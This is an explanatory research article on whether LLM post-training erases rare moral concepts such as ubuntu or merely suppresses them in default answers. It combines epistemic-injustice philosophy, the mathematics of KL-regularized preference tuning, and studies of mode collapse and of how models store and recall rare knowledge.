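# Does Post-Training Delete Rare Moral Concepts or Only Stop Models Using Them by Default?

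## What it means for a model to lose a moral concept or merely not use it

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers make the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a training program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so a user who types in an exam question may get more exam questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant.

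*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) lists earlier findings that post-training concentrates models on a single perspective and makes their responses less diverse. A moral concept that only a small community uses could therefore disappear from a model's answers altogether. Post-training may have destroyed the network's representation of the concept, the pretraining text may have contained too little of it for the model to learn, or the network may still contain it but produce it only when a user asks. If the network retains the concept, a better prompt can bring it back. Otherwise, the concept has to come from new training data or a full explanation in the prompt.

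### How a base model becomes an assistant

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. In preference tuning, people or AI judges compare answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers the judges would prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the judges' comparisons.

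These post-training methods shift the odds among possible answers by changing the same weights that store what the base model learned. So we can't rule out that they delete some concepts, even though none of them is designed to make the model forget.

A model's default is what it produces when the prompt specifies no perspective, culture or concept. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should switch once it becomes clear that the user is vegan. Moral answers also have defaults, including their framing, which is the set of moral concepts used to describe the situation before recommending anything. A model's steerability is how faithfully it switches when prompted to. A model can have a narrow default and remain fully steerable, so the default alone is weak evidence of what the model has retained.

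### Ubuntu as an example

Suppose a user writes that her brother borrowed money from her to open a shop, that the shop failed, and that he has stopped coming to family gatherings. She asks whether she should let the debt go. An assistant might weigh her finances against the relationship, recommend clear boundaries and suggest an honest conversation.

Ubuntu is a family of moral outlooks from Bantu-speaking Africa, often summarized as "a person is a person through other persons." An answer in terms of ubuntu would start instead with the estrangement between the brother and sister, which would be the main problem because it diminishes them both. The question would then be what duties each of them has so that they can live as brother and sister again.

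Ubuntu is well documented for a minority concept. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, drew on it for a theology of forgiveness, and scholars and encyclopedias discuss it at length. A model's success with ubuntu is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a concept recorded in only a few pages, though complete failure with ubuntu would suggest that it can't handle such concepts either.

Counting the word "ubuntu" in pretraining data is an unreliable way to measure how much a model encountered the concept. The count includes unrelated uses, because Ubuntu is also a popular version of the Linux operating system and the word often appears in online instructions for installing software. The count can also miss discussions of the concept, because the same outlook is called *utu* in Kenya and *umunthu* in Malawi, and a writer can describe it in English without using any African word.

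### What having a moral concept involves

A correct dictionary definition of ubuntu is weak evidence that a model has the concept. Suppose two replies both advise a woman to forgive her sibling's debt, one because resentment is bad for her health and the other because the breach has made both siblings less than they were. A model that has the concept should recognize that only the second reply expresses ubuntu. It should also be able to apply the concept to cases that were not discussed in those terms in its training data, such as a hospital's rule about visiting hours.

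Having a moral concept also involves drawing the right inferences from it. Under ubuntu, persons become persons through others, so someone who prospers by cutting off his relatives has lost something himself. A model that wrongly infers that a group may override a member whenever the majority finds that convenient has reduced ubuntu to plain collectivism. Finally, someone who has made a moral concept her own brings it up without a cue when a situation calls for it.

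A model may have some of these abilities without the others. It may also associate the word with the wrong content. Dominik (2025), in *Interpretive injustice*, distinguishes between ignorance, which comes from not engaging with a minority's ways of interpreting experience, and misinterpretation, in which dominant groups assign the wrong meanings. An assistant that turns every mention of ubuntu into advice about teamwork is closer to misinterpretation, but a test that only checks whether the word appears would score it as correct.

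The same worry applies to experiments that use a stand-in for ubuntu. Dierking and colleagues use six cultural-value dimensions, one of which runs from collectivism to individualism. A collectivist answer is probably the closest thing in their material to an ubuntu answer, but it can put the group first without addressing what makes someone a person. Collectivism is also a standard topic in English-language social science, so results about it concern a perspective that a base model has had ample chance to learn.

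### Five states and how to tell them apart

In the simplest state, the model *never learned* the concept because the pretraining text contained too little of it in its moral sense, so post-training had nothing to remove. At the opposite extreme, the assistant retains the concept and *uses it by default* wherever it fits.

*Default suppression* falls between these. The model still has the concept intact and uses it when the prompt calls for it, but seldom or never does so in default answers. We would expect this if the superficial alignment hypothesis were right. According to that hypothesis, a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, and post-training mainly selects a format for answers.

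A model can also represent a concept internally but fail to use it in its answers. This is a failure of readout, the step from what a model represents to what it answers. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, still differ between ubuntu cases and other cases. But the model picks the wrong reply when asked which one expresses ubuntu, or it gives its usual answer and labels it ubuntu. *Loss* is the remaining state, in which the model can no longer recognise or apply the concept, however anyone asks, and its activations no longer differ between cases that involve the concept and cases that don't.

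The table lists the results to expect in each state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see what information they can decode. Relearning is the amount of new training the model needs before it uses the concept properly.

| Test | Never learned | Used by default | Suppressed by default | Retained, not read out | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's answers | No sign of the concept | Concept appears where the text leads towards it | Concept appears where the text leads towards it | Concept appears where the text leads towards it | Concept appears where the text leads towards it |
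| Assistant's default answers | Absent | Present where it fits | Rare or absent | Rare or absent | Absent |
| Assistant's prompted answers | Vague or invented | Faithful | Faithful | Poor, often the usual framing | Poor, however the prompt puts it |
| Recognition | Near chance | Good | Good | Usually poor | Near chance |
| Probes | Nothing beyond related concepts | Concept decodable | Concept decodable | Concept decodable | Nothing beyond related concepts |
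| Relearning | Slow, as for a new concept | Nothing to relearn | Fast: a few examples change the default | Fast: a few examples restore recognition and use | Slow, about as for a new concept |

Testing an assistant cannot show whether it lost a concept such as ubuntu in post-training or never learned it. To claim that post-training deleted the concept, researchers also need evidence that the base model had it. Outsiders cannot get that evidence for many commercial assistants, because the companies have not released the base models.

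Loss and failed readout are just as hard to distinguish from a model's answers alone. Dierking and colleagues test recognition by showing a model a question, two possible responses and a description of one perspective, and asking which response expresses that perspective. If the model picks correctly but does not follow an instruction to answer from that perspective, they call this a "won't" failure. If it cannot match the response to the perspective at all, they call this a "can't" failure. A "won't" failure is good evidence that the concept survives, at least well enough for recognition. A "can't" failure is consistent with both loss and failed readout, because the test uses only the model's answers, so telling them apart requires the last two rows of the table.

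The relearning and probe tests both need a control. Ubuntu can be described in words any model already has (person, kin, depend, restore), so a model that was never trained on the concept might still learn it from a handful of examples. Fast relearning therefore points to retention only if it is faster than learning in a comparable model that never had the concept. A probe that separates ubuntu cases from others may be detecting talk of families rather than the concept itself.

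It helps to test for a concept with two kinds of prompt, one that explains it and one that only names it. A prompt that explains ubuntu gives the model much of the concept, so the model may succeed by matching phrases about togetherness. A prompt that gives only the name is a stricter test of what the weights retain, but a model could fail it by not connecting the name with a concept it has under another description.

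The boundaries between the states are not sharp. A model may bring up ubuntu when asked about a quarrel over a funeral in Soweto but not when asked about the same quarrel in Leeds.

### The human parallel

Philosophers have argued over a similar distinction in people since Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One wrong it describes is hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared means of interpretation puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her own experience. Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, a university employee whom a male professor sexually harassed before that concept was in circulation. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) recounts that Wood found the treatment upsetting and demeaning but knew that these words did not capture it. She and other women then met to compare experiences and arrived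 at the label "sexual harassment".

In Wood's case nobody had the concept, but critics replied that often some people do. Rebecca Mason, in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), objected that Fricker had described the interpretive resources of dominant groups as if they were everyone's. Marginalised groups may understand their experience well and have words for it that dominant groups ignore. A gap in the dominant resources could then be either an injustice that the marginalised suffer or blameworthy ignorance among the dominant. Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), called the blameworthy kind willful hermeneutical ignorance, in which dominant knowers refuse to acknowledge tools for understanding that marginalised people have developed.

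Kristie Dotson called the resulting harm contributory injustice. In her definition, as quoted in an online glossary, someone keeps using prejudiced interpretive resources out of willful ignorance and so damages another person's standing as a knower. The concept exists throughout, but the person causing the harm does not take it up.

Fricker replied that her account had always allowed for this. She used "the collective resource" to mean only the meanings that just about anyone can use and expect just about anyone else to understand, so a concept can be missing from it and still be widely used in one community. Her example is Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain, who thought of themselves as British citizens claiming their due while white Britons discussed whether to accept or reject them. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, agrees with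 her on this and sorts cases by whether the person herself, her own group or some other group has the relevant concept. Ubuntu would fall under what Goetze calls obstruction, where the concept has spread to some outsiders but not to everyone whose understanding matters.

Fricker also draws a distinction much like the one between loss and suppression. She discusses "white ignorance", the philosopher Charles Mills's term for a motivated failure of white people as a group to grasp the situation of their black compatriots. Most such cases, she argues, involve no shortage of concepts. British war films left out black soldiers from the Caribbean and Africa although the audience had every concept it needed to know about them, which resembles default suppression. She then imagines a less usual case, closer to loss, in which the dominant group suppresses the concepts that the knowledge would require,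 causing a real conceptual deficit.

Goetze also gives the example of the last member of an indigenous culture, whose neighbours do not share his understanding of hunting. Because nobody reinforces his use of the old concepts, he may gradually lose his grasp of them, until he cannot be sure he applies them correctly. A concept can be lost this way without anyone attacking it, and post-training data that never calls for ubuntu might conceivably have a similar effect.

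Writers on AI have tended to assume that the concept is missing. *Equity Bias* (2026) describes hermeneutical injustice in AI as occurring when systems lack the conceptual resources to interpret marginalised experiences. This definition covers a model that never learned ubuntu or lost it, but not one that retains the concept and never brings it up, even though the sister with the unpaid debt would get the same answer from either.

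*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes "generative hermeneutical erasure" as a wrong done to communities. In Mollema's account, language models suppress differences in how people conceptualise the world and present a "view from nowhere", which helps to wear down non-Western ways of knowing. Because this erasure happens among people, it could occur even if the concept remained intact in the model's weights.

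*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as the de-emphasis of something, for example in a system's outputs, relative to a better alternative that would do less to repeat an unjust pattern. It excludes research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model's weights. A finding of erasure in this sense is therefore compatible with every state in the table except regular use by default.

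### Where the parallel fails

Fricker and her critics disagree about how concepts are spread among social groups, which can talk to one another or refuse to. A single model has one set of weights, learned from the writing of many groups at once, so it contains no separate communities, one of which could go on using ubuntu while the others ignored it. If anything, the base model is loosely like a pool of everything the groups have written, and the assistant's default is like the narrower stock of meanings that nearly everyone shares.

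A model also lacks the motives that these accounts attribute to people. Pohlhaus's dominant knowers refuse to use certain concepts, and Mills's have an interest in not knowing. An assistant that omits ubuntu has no social position to protect, and any blame falls on the people who chose the data, wrote the examples or judged the answers. Wood herself was worse off for lacking a concept she needed in her own life, but when a model lacks ubuntu, the harm falls on the user, or on the community whose outlook never comes up, rather than on the model.

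Wood also experienced harassment before she had a name for it. *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* treats a missing label as only one kind of gap and also considers how people understand themselves without words, through their bodies. A model trained only on text has no experience of harassment or a family quarrel that it could later learn to describe, so if it has the concept of ubuntu at all, it learned it from what people wrote.

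The tests for people and models also differ. Adding a sentence to the request may get a suppressed model to use a concept fluently, but it doesn't usually do that for a listener who won't take up another group's concept. Fricker had to work from a memoir, a novel and the recollections of immigrants' children, whereas researchers studying a model can save a copy from before post-training, ask both versions the question about the brother's debt, compare their activations and retrain each one on the same few examples.

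## What the training objective predicts for a rare framing

Preference tuning has an exact mathematical objective, so researchers can calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer. If a framing such as ubuntu starts out rare, a modestly lower reward can nearly remove it from that model's default answers, although its probability never reaches zero. How often the model uses ubuntu when a user asks for it depends on how the reward scores answers to such requests.

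### The best possible answer probabilities

A model assigns some probability to every answer it could give to the question about the brother's unpaid debt. RLHF changes these probabilities to raise the average reward. Developers also add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because a model that maximised reward alone could produce strange text that happens to score well.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, divide each answer's new probability by its base probability, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the trained model gives. If training has changed nothing, the result is zero. The objective is then:

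average reward − β × KL divergence

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a small β lets training move the model further. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small one here.

Write p₀(y) for the base probability of an answer y, p(y) for its new probability and r(y) for its reward. If we increase p(y) by a tiny amount, the objective changes at the rate

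r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) − β

At the optimum, this rate has to be the same for every answer. Otherwise we could improve the objective by moving a little probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, go through the same derivation and point out that the objective is strictly concave, so there is no second optimum elsewhere. DPO aims at the same optimum.

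The formula is easiest to use as a comparison between two answers, because Z cancels. If one answer's reward is lower than the other's by some deficit, then

new odds = base odds × exp(−deficit / β)

Each additional β of deficit divides the odds by about 2.7. The odds shrink exponentially but never reach zero, so any answer the base model could give remains possible.

Developers usually start preference tuning from the SFT model. In that case, the SFT model's probabilities replace the base model's, and any reduction from SFT is in addition to any from preference tuning.

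### An illustrative example

Suppose a base model frames 2% of its answers about the debt in terms of ubuntu by default, and 90% when the prompt asks for ubuntu. These two numbers are invented, but the other values follow from the formula. The table also lists how many answers a researcher would have to sample for a 95% chance of seeing the framing at least once.

| Reward deficit | Default prompt | Samples needed | Prompt that asks for ubuntu | Samples needed |
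|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 149 | 90% | 2 |
| 2β | 0.28% | about 1,090 | 55% | 4 |
| 5β | 0.014% | about 21,800 | 5.7% | 51 |

With a deficit of 5β, the model would still produce ubuntu in response to one in eighteen requests for it. But a researcher who sampled a thousand default answers would have an 87% chance of seeing no ubuntu, and might reasonably conclude that the model had lost the concept.

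The right-hand side of the table applies the same reward penalty to ubuntu even when the user has asked for it, but a judge who sees such a request will probably prefer a reply that follows it. If that preference turns the deficit of 2β into an advantage of 2β, the share on request rises from 90% to 98.5%, while the default share still falls to 0.28%. The same training would then suppress the framing by default and make the model more steerable towards it. But a reward model trained on few such requests may have learned only that replies about kinship and personhood tend to lose, and may score them down even when the user asks for them.

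A framing also covers many different answers, which won't all receive the same reward. Suppose nine in ten ubuntu answers have a reward deficit of 5β and the other tenth have none. The average deficit is 4.5β, and if every ubuntu answer had that deficit, they would make up 0.02% of all answers after training. With the uneven deficits, they make up about 0.22%, ten times as much, and about 94% of them come from the tenth with no deficit. Those may be the answers that most resemble the usual advice, with a sentence about togetherness added. So the word could still appear in default answers at a measurable rate while answers that show a grasp of the concept become far rarer.

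### Why the same formula supports opposite claims about collapse

Juneja and colleagues train one model to plant errors in mathematical solutions and another to detect them, and they want the first to keep producing varied errors. In an appendix, they use the formula to prove that if the original model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. They describe this as avoiding mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to one or a few kinds of answer.

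GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula but state the opposite view in their title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. No one would ever see the alternative, although its probability is still above zero.

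Both results hold because they concern different properties. Juneja and colleagues require only that every answer keeps a nonzero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as diverse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. An ubuntu framing at 0.014% meets the first requirement but not the second, if it deserves to count as a good answer. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty weight approaches zero. The second property matters more to users, but the first offers some reassurance that a concept has not gone for good, since a framing that remains possible can still turn up under a different prompt.

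GX-Chen and colleagues also show that when two answers have the same reward, their odds stay where the base model put them, whatever the value of β. If ubuntu answers earn the same reward as answers in the usual framing, they therefore stay at 2%. To become as common as the usual framing, they would need a reward advantage of about 3.9β.

Their remedy builds that advantage into training. The developer picks a reward threshold for a good answer, then raises the reward of the rarer answers that already exceed it until the optimal policy gives every good answer equal probability. This would help a rare framing such as ubuntu only if the original reward model scored answers that use it above the threshold.

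Without the KL penalty, a rare framing can fall further behind a common one even when both earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that only maximises average reward. In their idealised setting, the push an answer receives is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the usual framing has a probability of 78%, ubuntu 2% and plainly bad answers 20%, and that both framings earn a reward of 1 while bad answers earn 0. The usual framing then gets a push 39 times as strong as ubuntu's, so the gap between them widens. Sinha and colleagues regard the KL penalty as merely opposing this pressure. At the exact optimum the penalty fully offsets it, but a real training run may use a very small β or stop before reaching the optimum.

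### Where a reward deficit can come from

The ubuntu answer can end up with a lower reward even if no judge dislikes it, simply because fewer judges prefer it. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the odds of judges preferring one answer to another equal exp(reward difference). If 60% of judges prefer the usual answer about the debt and 40% prefer the ubuntu answer, the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a β of 0.1, that gap is 4.1β, and the ubuntu framing falls from 2% to 0.035%.

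Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. In their simplest case, with no KL penalty, a 51% to 49% split among judges is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. The paper cites earlier reports of 23% and 37% disagreement in preference labelling, so close splits are realistic.

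The KL penalty prevents that outcome but introduces a bias. With β equal to 1, the formula multiplies the base model's odds by the judges' odds. If the base model gives two answers equally often, the trained model reproduces the judges' split. But if the base model frames 2% of its answers in terms of ubuntu and 40% of judges prefer those answers, the trained model uses that framing only 1.3% of the time. Even if 60% of judges preferred them, the share would rise only to 3%. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias persists even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

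To see whether this matters in practice, Xiao and colleagues had two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The models often gave nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weak evidence about framings because the probability of a whole answer is a product over all its words, so two answers that make the same moral point can have very lopsided odds just because one is longer, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their alternative penalty, designed to make the model match the judges' split, reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Under such a method, a minority framing would appear as often as judges voted for it, which might still be rarely.

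Annotators may also systematically favour familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report this "typicality bias" in preference data, in line with findings from cognitive psychology. They argue that it is a central cause of mode collapse and would operate even with a perfect training algorithm.

A bias of this kind would reduce the rarest framings by the largest factor. As a simple model, suppose familiarity adds β × log(base probability) to the reward of each of two framings, and judges find them equally good in every other respect. Putting this into the formula squares the base odds, so a framing that starts at 2% falls to about 0.04%, while one that starts at 20% falls to about 6%. But a text's familiarity to judges is not the same as its probability under a base model. Judges from southern Africa might find an ubuntu answer more familiar than advice about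 boundaries, so the choice of judges affects the size and even the direction of the bias.

A third possibility is that the reward gives top scores to only a narrow range of moral answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected moral questions to have more varied good answers than mathematical ones, and found signs of the opposite. They used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with weighted criteria written by people, such as the considerations a good answer should raise. The reward adds up the criteria that an answer meets and subtracts points for faults. GPT-5 was too expensive to judge answers throughout training, so they trained a small model to imitate its grading. The small model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgements for the main set of dilemmas and 69% for a second set that tests reasoning within particular ethical theories.

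They then trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four methods that maximise reward and one, FlowRL, that trains the model to give each answer a probability in line with its reward. The most successful was DAPO, a reward-maximising method, which raised Qwen's score on the main dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67, compared with 0.60 for FlowRL. To explain why FlowRL had no advantage, the researchers plotted 500 high-reward answers to each question, with similar meanings placed close together. In the six examples they show, answers to mathematical problems form several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas are concentrated in one.

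In one dilemma, a fashion blogger has to choose between reviewing a poor dress honestly and writing a dishonest review that would help her career. Six answers, two from each of three training methods, all weigh trust against career benefits, then recommend an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. Even the answers from the method meant to preserve variety differed mostly in wording.

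This does not show that other framings would have been worse answers. The plotted answers came from the models, so a framing they rarely produced had little chance of appearing. Six plots are also a small sample. The ethical theories in the second set are utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and justice as fairness, all well documented in English, so the study never tested a rare moral concept. Its authors also say that the findings depend on how one defines the reward.

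Still, the scoring system could produce a deficit. An ubuntu answer to the blogger might start from what deceiving her readers does to her as a person. If the criteria give no credit for that point, and the answer omits a listed consideration worth 10% of the positive weight, its reward drops by 0.1. That deficit equals β when β is 0.1 and 100β when β is 0.001.

### What the formula leaves out

The guarantee that no answer's probability reaches zero applies to preference tuning with a KL penalty, which supervised fine-tuning usually lacks. If each training prompt has a single target answer, the optimum is to give that answer a probability of one, as Dierking and colleagues point out, which leaves zero for every alternative. If a prompt has several target answers, the optimum reproduces their proportions, so a framing that none of them uses also gets zero. Real training stops well short of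 this, but example answers that never mention ubuntu still lower its probability on those prompts, and the objective doesn't limit how far it can fall.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, but it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and can produce a different model. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that its loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred answer has become relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% while the rejected answer falls from 2% to 0.1%, the preferred answer goes from five times as likely as the rejected one to fifty times as likely, so the loss improves. But almost seven percentage points of probability have gone to answers that no judge compared.

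*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this "likelihood displacement" and shows that it can be severe. When models were trained to refuse unsafe prompts, probability moved from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. The risk was greatest when the preferred and rejected responses were similar, and filtering out such pairs could prevent the problem. Comparisons between moral framings may well involve similar pairs, because two replies can give the same advice about the debt in nearly the same words and differ only in the reason. A judge's choice between them might then raise or lower the probability of a third framing that was in neither reply. Some developers add a term to DPO that keeps the preferred answer likely, but it doesn't directly protect framings outside the comparison.

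RLHF can also fall short of its optimum because, in practice, it learns from answers that the model generates during training. Once a framing appears in only 0.014% of answers, a training run may seldom or never sample it on a given prompt. The reward model then has little chance to score it, so even a reward that would favour a very good ubuntu answer may have no effect.

The largest gap in the formula is that it gives each prompt its own optimum, although a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on thousands of ordinary questions about debts and quarrels can therefore change how the model responds to an explicit request for ubuntu, even if no judge ever marked such a response down. Training on explicit requests could also help keep the framing available for other prompts. Dierking and colleagues found that defaults collapse as training pressure rises, which fits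 the formula, but the formula cannot predict how far such a change will spread across prompts.

It also describes only the probabilities of answers, not what the network represents. A network that merely suppresses ubuntu and one that has lost it could therefore both reach a default share of 0.014%, and they would receive the same reward and penalty if they gave the same answers to the training prompts.

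## Whether the base model had the rare concept to begin with

Post-training can delete a concept only if the base model learned it. Nobody seems to have measured how often base models learn rare moral concepts, so the closest evidence comes from rare facts. The strongest recent models store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested, including obscure ones, though they often fail to recall them. Small models fail to store many of these facts, so an assistant built on a small base model may lack a rare moral concept because the base model never learned it.

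### Rare facts in the pretraining text

A model's accuracy on factual questions depends heavily on how often its pretraining text covers the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They tested BLOOM-176B on trivia questions, and it answered 25% correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand.

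The rarer questions don't seem to have been harder in themselves. When people answered a second set of questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data, but barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had mostly failed those already. If the base model had likewise seen too few documents about ubuntu to learn the concept, post-training would have nothing to delete.

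Frequency is as hard to measure for facts as it is for ubuntu. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. They also checked by hand 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

One study extrapolated from its results to estimate that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. Later work casts doubt on the estimate's assumption that a wrong answer means the model never stored the fact.

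### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the text leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two followed the order of the original sentence, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

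GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, and it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

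Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks, but it passed the recall test only if it answered all four questions correctly. The subject of a little-read Wikipedia page may still appear far more often in training data than a concept found only in local writing. The 13 models included no base version of any assistant, so we can't tell whether the recall failures began in pretraining or post-training.

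The Gemma 3 model with one billion weights failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

Even a large sample of answers can miss something that a model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three assistants with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe on separate questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. On average, the probe ranked answers 40% better than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

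For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. We would expect this if a model retained a concept but couldn't express it in its answers. For example, when Gekhman and colleagues asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a 76% probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, but the probe ranked Volvo Buses first.

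The software that generates answers can hide rare knowledge further. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard settings often discard the least likely next words. If a rare framing depended on one of those words, it could disappear from a model's answers while its probability was still above zero.

Some post-training makes stored facts easier to reach. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three assistants with a reward for correct short answers and tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. The trained models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions for which 128 samples before training had not produced the right answer. The original models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made existing answers more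 likely. It brought no reliable gain on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models had started at about 4–5% accuracy. This kind of training would make ubuntu easier to reach only if the reward favoured it.

### Moral norms outside the West

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, come closer to moral concepts, although they tested English-language models that are now old. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they wrote pairs of sentences that passed opposite judgements on the same act, such as getting a divorce in a particular country, and measured which judgement the model gave a higher probability. They compared the results with average answers to moral questions in the World Values Survey, covering 19 topics in 55 countries.

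The correlation was 0.41 for GPT-3 and 0.21 for a large version of GPT-2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-3 reached 0.85 on a set of less disputed judgements by English speakers, such as that one should not kill. The models matched opinion in rich Western countries better than elsewhere. For other countries, GPT-3 rated political violence and wife-beating as more acceptable than survey respondents there did. So the model had associated these countries with the wrong norms, which is different from having no information about them. Ramezani and Xu couldn't tell whether the training text lacked local norms or described them from an outsider's perspective.

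Fine-tuning GPT-2 on individual survey responses raised its correlation with country-and-topic pairs left out of training from 0.27 to 0.83, but lowered its correlation with the English speakers' judgements from 0.80 to 0.71. Training on one set of norms can therefore weaken a model's grasp of another, though here the weakened grasp was of the majority's norms.

The training probably did not mainly uncover norms GPT-2 already had. When Ramezani and Xu left whole countries out of the training data, the correlation still rose from 0.23 to 0.76, but the model had seen how people in other countries judged every topic and could have reused those judgements. When they left out whole topics, the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.51.

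### How far facts can stand in for moral concepts

A country's average verdict on divorce is still a fact about opinion, which a model could learn without having the moral concepts behind it. Similarly, a model can recall the definition of ubuntu, "a person is a person through other persons", as it recalls Dante's birthplace, and the storage test that Calderon and colleagues used could detect that it had memorised the sentence. But it can't answer the sister by recall alone, because no document covers what the sentence implies for her and her brother's debt.

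None of the research on stored facts tests this step. Gekhman and colleagues define knowing a fact in a way that does not require knowing closely related facts, so a model can count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France even if it does not know that Paris is in France.

Results about facts could therefore overestimate how well models know moral concepts, because a few documents may be enough to store a definition but not to teach a model to use the concept. They could also underestimate it, because a model might be able to reconstruct much of ubuntu from what it has learned about kinship and obligation. It can't work out a stranger's birthplace that way, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that were easy to guess.

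Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple-choice tests, where models only had to recognise the answer, reverse questions were no harder. Asking for an ubuntu answer is like asking a direct question, because the user names the concept and the model supplies the content. Without that request, the model has to get from a family quarrel to the concept, as in a reverse question. If concepts behave like facts here, even a base model might explain ubuntu and recognise it in a reply, yet seldom bring it up when given only the quarrel. Its absence from default answers would then be partly a result of pretraining.

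### Item-by-item studies of forgetting

Average scores before and after post-training can hide the loss of a concept the base model had learned, because gains elsewhere may cancel it out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead compared answers to each question before and after post-training. They covered 12 public benchmarks and almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Teaching base models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more in the groups they labelled "Culture" and "Knowledge" and less in larger models.

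The "Culture" result provides little evidence about moral traditions, because the questions in that group are about sports and film recommendations. The moral questions were in a "Safety" group, which Harmon and colleagues left out of comparisons with base models. Base models usually need a few worked examples in the prompt, and these would have biased other tests in the group.

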